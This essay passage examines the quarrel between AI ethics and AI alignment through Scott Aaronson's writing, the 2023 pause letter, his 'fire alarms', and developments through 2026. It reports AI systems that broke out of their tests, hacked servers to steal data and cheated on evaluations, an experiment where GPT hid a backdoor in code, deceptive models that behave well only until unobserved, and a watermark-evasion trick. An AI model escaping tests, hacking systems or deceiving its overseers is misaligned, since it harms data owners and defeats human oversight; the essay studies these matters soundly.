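Someone who says that GPT is a scam that will never amount to anything, and also that it could take over the world, owes an explanation. One reader, Damian, offered the analogy of a man who says he is building a gun and straps a thousand fireworks to a stick. The result is a bad gun but a dangerous object. Aaronson called such explanations logically conceivable but "strained", because the feats people feared, such as designing a supervirus or persuading humans to let GPT run critical infrastructure, would all be impressive. He is right about a takeover,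 since a system would have to be clever to outwit everybody, but wrong about disasters in general, because a government could put a bad system in charge of a power grid without any persuasion from the system.

People who fit the description are harder to find. The computer scientist Ernest Davis signed the letter, and a month earlier had written on Aaronson's blog that "GPT is piffle", a word that reappears in the March question. But Davis had also compared GPT to Covid and to the attack on the US Capitol, and called it a "technological disease". These remarks combine scorn for a product with alarm about its effects on society, and don't mention extinction. Aaronson also named Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, as a signatory who was still sceptical. Marcus had just published a piece whose title begins "I am not afraid of robots". Both men had an answer to the question, though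 it was fair to ask them, because the letter they signed also raised much more dramatic fears.

Bender and Gebru didn't sign the letter calling for a pause. Fortune (2023) quoted Bender as saying that the risks and harms "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Aaronson mentioned in the comments in March that Bender had declined to sign. Yet in April he wrote as if the people who call the models "stochastic parrots" were the same people who want a pause, which is unfair to the two best-known users of the phrase.

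### Crying wolf

Aaronson also had a practical worry that applies even if the critics are consistent. He wrote in February that if they call every rude or confidently wrong answer a "dangerous alignment failure" and demand that companies withdraw the model, the public will quickly stop taking them seriously. People will conclude that "AI safety" means elitist scolds who want to keep the new toys for themselves, and they won't listen when something serious happens. He proposed keeping the term "dangerous alignment failure" for cases where a model actually harms someone or helps someone with propaganda, cheating or fraud.

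This is good advice, and it is more generous to AI ethics than the argument Aaronson made in April. Under his rule, a voice scam counts as dangerous, and so does a hiring program that keeps people from getting interviews, whether or not the underlying model is impressive.

A commenter called FeepingCreature objected from the alignment side that if AI improves very suddenly, the first actual harm to a person might be human extinction, which would make a rule of waiting for actual harm useless. Aaronson called this scenario utterly implausible. He argued that any learner needs feedback from the world, even an AI learning to kill all humans, and that the kinds of AI that work need far more trial and error than people do. The break-outs of 2026 are some evidence for his view, since they were serious warnings and did not cause human extinction.

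Aaronson also reassured McCormack in the same thread that a model not smart enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis probably wouldn't be smart enough to invent nanotechnology that instantly wipes out the human race. A model has since proved the hypothesis, so this argument is no longer reassuring, although the proof doesn't show that any model can invent such nanotechnology.

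## Whether the two camps should join forces

An alliance would require AI ethics researchers to accept that human extinction is worth working on, and some of the best known think such work does harm. Bender and Hanna (2026) argue this at length in an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. Alex Hanna is director of research at DAIR, Gebru's institute. The week before they recorded the episode, Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, whose speakers included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Bender, Hanna and their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, played clips of the panel and stopped them to object.

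### The case against existential-risk work

Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in asides and spent most of the event on doom. Maréchal argued that Silicon Valley is trying to sell the idea of machines replacing human labour wholesale, and presents it as both wonderful and terrifying. They also objected to where this kind of talk places responsibility. Sanders had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Maréchal answered that nobody discusses bombs as if they had agency, since people decide how many to build and when to use them.

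The point about responsibility is a good one, but alignment research still has a purpose. Hanna said the danger comes from the "hooks" people give a model and the control they hand over to it. Aaronson (2026) noted in August that the AIs that broke out of their tests had hacked into servers to steal data. The companies running those tests are accountable, but they hadn't given the models access to those servers, so someone still has to find out why the models broke into them.

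Tegmark had told the panel to visit a zoo and see whether the smartest species was the one in the cages. Hanna doubted that domination comes from greater intelligence, and Bender added that viruses and bacteria can kill us too. Hanna is right that one comparison between humans and animals can't establish a general rule. Bender's example shows that unintelligent things can be deadly, which is no reason to worry less about intelligent ones.

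Another objection is ideological. Longtermism is the view that the distant future matters enormously because so many people may live in it. Bender mocked a figure of 10^58 future people. If that figure is taken at face value, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^48 saves ten billion lives on average, more than are alive today, and no present injustice could matter as much. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader objection in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people and ideas, and that the pursuit of human-level AI carries on aims of twentieth-century eugenics.

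This is a reason to look hard at who funds alignment research and whose interests it counts. It can't settle whether an AI could escape human control, because a claim with objectionable origins can still be true. The worry about extinction also no longer depends on counting 10^58 future people. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that many forecasts of transformative AI had shrunk from decades to less than ten years, and proposes that people stop calling the risk "long-term". Anyone who believes those forecasts can worry about extinction purely for the sake of people alive today.

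### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the alignment side (which he calls "AI safety"), began his essay with Aaronson's joke about the Judean liberation fronts. He expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Alignment researchers objected to hearing that their own subject was pernicious, but hardly ever told him that they objected to the work AI ethicists do. His evidence comes from his reading and conversations, so it may be lopsided. A camp with rich backers also has less need to ask the other to step back.

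He then asked whether the crowding-out is real. If the total attention to AI's effects on society is fixed, any attention alignment gains must come at the expense of ethics. But alarm about extinction could also increase the total, and some of the increase could go to ethics. Häggström cites two preliminary studies. One tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023 and found a substantial net increase over the rest of that year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were raising interest in everything to do with AI at the time, so the letters may explain little of the increase. The other was an experiment in which people who had first read about alignment worries expressed more support for work on ethics problems. The experiment avoids this confounding, but it measured opinions rather than budgets.

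The general claim that talk of existential risk crowds out AI ethics has little support. Hanna's complaint about Sanders is harder to dismiss, because a panel has a fixed length, so time spent on extinction leaves less for labour.

Häggström thinks a more basic question is whether the risk is real. If it is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called it, then money spent on it is wasted, and if it isn't, asking researchers to drop it is reckless. He says that critics rarely explain why they think the risk is negligible, and he turns to psychology to explain why they dismiss it. He does so too quickly, because someone who thinks the burden of proof lies with the people predicting the end of the world may not feel obliged to write a rebuttal. Still, the podcast contains much more mockery than argument. Maréchal's best argument, that much of her job consists of mentoring people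 and handling relationships, is about whether AI can replace workers, and a system could be dangerous without being a good mentor.

### The religion charge and Reform alignment

Critics also say that alignment is an end-times religion, with prophets, scriptures and a god that doesn't exist yet. In *Reform AI Alignment*, in November 2022, Aaronson granted that there was some truth in this. He answered that technological progress, unlike the subject matter of the old religions, happens whether or not anyone believes in it, as it did when airplanes made something like Icarus's dream real.

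That reply gives a reason to expect powerful AI, but not to expect that the AI will turn on us, and Aaronson himself said he wasn't predicting paperclips. By September 2026 he had stopped resisting the comparison. He agreed that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known proponent, comes across as a messianic prophet. But he wrote that after AI had solved famous open problems, believing in the coming machine god was like accepting Jesus after he has returned on a cloud, the "epistemic bare minimum". Again, the evidence is mostly about AI's power, and there is much less about whether AI will be hostile. In August he had noted that the AIs that broke out were trying to cheat on tests people had given them, and weren't following strange goals of their own.

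Aaronson made a more damaging concession about method in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on alignment research. He said that much of the early work had seemed to him "almost a form of theology", since it tried to deduce what an arbitrarily powerful mind would do. He argued that scientists need either experiments or a clear mathematical theory to find out when they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory for decades before it had interesting experiments, and deep learning has enormous amounts of data but hardly any theory. Alignment, he said, had spent decades without either.

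He thought this had just changed, because models like GPT had given researchers something to test ideas on. That is the basis of what he called Reform alignment, as opposed to the Orthodox alignment of Yudkowsky and MIRI, the institute associated with him. Aaronson listed eight differences between them, of which three matter most for AI ethics:

- Orthodox researchers worry almost entirely about an AI that deceives people while it works to destroy them. Reform researchers worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon.
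- Orthodox researchers have little interest in safety work on existing systems. Reform researchers think such work is one of the only ways to learn which ideas are promising.
- Orthodox researchers expect little from public outreach. Reform researchers feel close to a moral duty to win broad public support for their policies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that Aaronson had described these three Orthodox positions basically correctly, if a bit lopsidedly, and that the positions themselves were right. He guessed that people would be able to destroy the world with AI only about a year before AI could do it alone. He put the chance that they would do so in that year at around 5%, and thought the risk from a misaligned AI was much higher. He added that the public accepts vaccines because it trusts experts, so the people to convince are the experts.

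His objection about research was the hardest to answer. He agreed that feedback from reality is valuable, and said the lack of it was why the Orthodox were so pessimistic. But he asked how, concretely, studying the failures of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would show which methods work on an agent that may be deceiving its makers.

### The case for one field

Aaronson (2023) reused the title *Reform AI Alignment* for a talk in May 2023. On one slide, he put AI ethics, "worried about AI-Dystopia", next to AI alignment, "worried about Paperclipalypse", and advised people to start wherever they can make progress, whatever their worry. His reason, which he had already given to Filan, was that if we can't stop GPT from explaining how to make bombs or from seeming to endorse racist views, we have little hope of aligning something smarter than ourselves. He compared this to P versus NP, the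 most famous open problem in his field. Researchers have solved many problems that seem to lie on any path to an answer, though nobody knows how long the path is.

Aaronson also argued that if a continuous path leads from today's models to dangerous ones, safety methods should develop alongside it, and if there is no such path, there may be less to worry about. The second claim doesn't follow, because an AI that became dangerous abruptly would be the worst case. He admitted this a few minutes later, when he said that in such a scenario it sounds like we're doomed.

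So his answer to Kokotajlo depends on deception developing gradually. He expected AIs that lie badly to appear before any that lie well. In his example, GPT was supposed to write a sorting program that treated the number five differently without anyone noticing. It named the telltale condition "not five", but made it true when the number was five. He compared its skill at deceit to a preschooler's. The break-outs of 2026 fit this expectation fairly well. But people only see the deceptions that fail, so the record would consist of clumsy attempts whether or not there were also skilful ones.

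Some of the work on Aaronson's slides bears more directly on Kokotajlo's question than bad pictures from DALL-E do. One example starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". In Aaronson's version, a thing is grue if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every green emerald seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". A deceptive model poses the same problem, because a model that behaves well only until it no longer has to will match its training data as closely as one that simply behaves well. Aaronson thinks the key is sparsity, roughly a preference for rules with few ingredients, which is enforced by the design of neural networks and the usual ways of training them. That would help if good behaviour is the simpler rule, but it is far from obvious that it is.

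Watermarking appeals to both camps but is a less convincing reason for them to work together. Aaronson's slides show that a user can defeat it by asking for an essay with "pineapple" between every two words and then deleting the pineapples. We learn something from this about people who want to evade a safeguard, but little about a machine that wants to evade one.

Aaronson's advice to start where you can make progress also favours the alignment camp's idea of progress. An engineer can measure whether a filter or a watermark works, but many of the questions in AI ethics are about who owns the models, whose work went into them and who is responsible for the damage, and no experiment on GPT will settle those. A single field that followed his advice would probably absorb the technical part of AI ethics and leave the rest unaddressed.

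### The Frankenpause

The pause letter of March 2023 tested the idea of an alliance. In *AI safety*, written that April, Aaronson imagined a reader asking why the ethics and alignment people shouldn't "strategically join forces", since both had reasons to want AI slowed down. He thought the letter was an attempt to engineer just that, and called the result a "Frankenpause". A few people closer to AI ethics signed, but Bender, Gebru and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan declined because, by Aaronson's account, signing would have legitimised "the gross nerds and their sci-fi fantasies".

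The parody is partly accurate. In a statement published through DAIR, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their listed co-authors on the parrot paper criticised the letter for fearmongering and hype, and called longtermism a dangerous ideology. But they agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and stop exploiting workers. A six-month halt to training larger models would have achieved none of this. Aaronson's version leaves out that they had their own programme, which included the kind of watermarking he was building at OpenAI.

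Aaronson didn't sign either, though he sympathised with many of the letter's goals. He considered each camp's assumptions in turn, and didn't think those of AI ethics justified a pause. Extending his comparison with the printing press and radio, he argued that the same reasoning would have delayed nearly every new technology until committees of experts had approved it. He asked how anyone could study a technology's social effects before society uses it. Drug trials are a partial answer, since they test a drug on a few people before it is sold to everybody. He also thought the ethics camp wanted to keep GPT-like tools from spreading through society much more than it wanted to stop research on larger models. The DAIR statement mainly called for rules for the companies.

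Aaronson agreed that a pause was urgently needed if one accepted the assumptions of AI alignment, but he didn't accept them. Everything depended on whether a "sharp turn" might come between one GPT and the next, with existential danger appearing very suddenly, and he didn't know how to judge how likely that was. A month earlier, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he had estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

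His number was so low partly because he rejected the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He argued that education has tended to improve people's goals as well as their abilities, so a mind that had mastered moral philosophy and still cared only about paperclips would be strange, though he admitted it was possible. Häggström answers a similar argument by saying that it confuses facts with values, since an AI can know exactly why we think killing is wrong and not care. This seems logically right, but Aaronson's claim was about what is likely. However, all his evidence came from human beings, who start out with a good deal in common.

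Aaronson concluded that the two camps' efforts "haven't yet met at any single argument" he could wholeheartedly endorse. But a pause could make sense even if the camps support it for different reasons. Suppose someone gives the ethics case for a pause a 30% chance of being right and the alignment case a 20% chance, and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one is right is then 44%, higher than either alone. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a pause would do, and here his practical objections were stronger. The companies that would have to stop hadn't been consulted about the letter. "More powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning. The pause would have held back OpenAI while its competitors caught up, and it might have led to a faster and more disruptive jump later. Since he was working for OpenAI, readers had reason to discount his point about competitors, but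 his other objections don't depend on who makes them.

### Fire alarms

In place of the pause, Aaronson proposed that people name "fire alarms" in advance, along with what companies and governments should do if one goes off. Two of his own had already gone off: students had used chatbots to cheat, and a depressed person had died by suicide after talking to one. He listed five more:

- someone uses a chatbot to commit fraud by imitating another person's writing style
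- a chatbot helps a hacker find security holes that are then exploited
- a child dies because the parents followed a chatbot's wrong medical advice
- an intelligence agency uses a chatbot to mass-produce propaganda
- a chatbot helps a terrorist make weapons for an attack

This is the closest he came to a programme for both camps, since people can want a plan for any of these without believing in superintelligence. It would also make forecasts useful. If the trend across models suggests that the next one will be able to do something on the list, there is a clear case for delaying it, and testers know what to look for before release. The Alignment Research Center had done something like this with GPT-4, testing among other things whether it could deceive workers hired online. Aaronson wanted all of society to have a say in what such tests should cover.

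The commenter Seth Finkelstein copied out the five alarms with "Internet" in place of "chatbot" and asked what should have been done about those. He was applying Aaronson's own standard, since Aaronson had just said that he rejected any argument against AI that would have worked equally well against older technologies. Aaronson replied that the internet had ended up mostly in the hands of large companies that respond somewhat to social pressure, and that AI might go the same way. This is a reasonable forecast, but it leaves open what anyone should do in response to an alarm. Another commenter, Roger Schlafly, remembered people predicting that the first death caused by a self-driving car would end the whole project, and said that nobody now cared. He expected the same with language models.

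At least two more alarms have gone off since. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations had used its models, and Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to find and exploit security holes. The break-outs of 2026 weren't on the list, because Aaronson had imagined a hacker using a chatbot, not a model hacking by itself. The list's bigger weakness was that it didn't include responses. Aaronson asked his readers what the responses should be but proposed none himself, so an alarm could go off without any agreement on what to do about it. In August 2026 he hoped that the world would take the break-outs more seriously than it had taken many similar warnings.

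### The alliance in 2026

Finkelstein also called the idea of an alliance "a pundit fantasy". He joked that the "Gebs", after Gebru, fear that racist humans will use a super-GPT, while the "Yuds", after Yudkowsky, fear that a super-GPT will be racist against humans. He argued that the ideological differences go very deep and matter to the people involved. He also thought that nobody with real power was listening to either group. He said the Gebs might get a concession or two for publicity, but the Yuds would get nothing they recommended.

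Aaronson has been right so far about Bender. Sanders is attempting something close to the alliance Aaronson described. He campaigns with nurses', teachers' and car workers' unions against the AI industry, and he also wants a pause and a treaty to prevent extinction. Maréchal praised his event with the unions and agreed with him that the technology is awful. But she called an alliance between progressives and effective altruists an example of the "enemy of my enemy is my friend" fallacy, which she thought was spreading in Washington partly because effective altruists were putting so much money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Bender said that neither effective altruists nor their opponents on the tech right represent most people on the planet. That objection is about whom to trust with power, so more evidence about what AI can do won't remove it.

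Finkelstein's forecast about power has proved less accurate. In September, Dario Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. The risks he listed include losing control of AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. His critics on the alignment side say his proposal doesn't go far enough. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a group Kokotajlo founded, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China. The people arguing over how far to slow down no longer seem to need the AI ethics camp's signatures, which removes much of the tactical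 reason for a Frankenpause.

Aaronson has moved a long way towards the alignment camp. In February 2026 he hosted a talk by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky (Aaronson, 2026). In March he reviewed *The AI Doc*, a documentary that presents the views of Bender and Gebru alongside those of alignment researchers and company heads (Aaronson, 2026). He summed up its message as a call to demand that elected leaders steer AI in a "pro-human direction", because the company heads are trapped in a race they can't leave by themselves. He said he would have a hard time improving on that message. In September he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in our lifetimes.

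In 2023 Aaronson said that a pause was urgent if the alignment camp's assumptions were true, and that he wanted global coordination well before AI became existentially dangerous. He has since accepted more of those assumptions, so he has less reason to oppose a slowdown. But he can agree that AI is the greatest challenge without agreeing that it will probably kill us, and he still described the future as enormously uncertain. In the September post he encouraged mathematicians to move into alignment research but took no position on a pause. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the past week had felt much as he would have imagined the start of a singularity, and that he hoped it would stay confined to hard mathematics. He didn't say in that post whether anyone should slow down.
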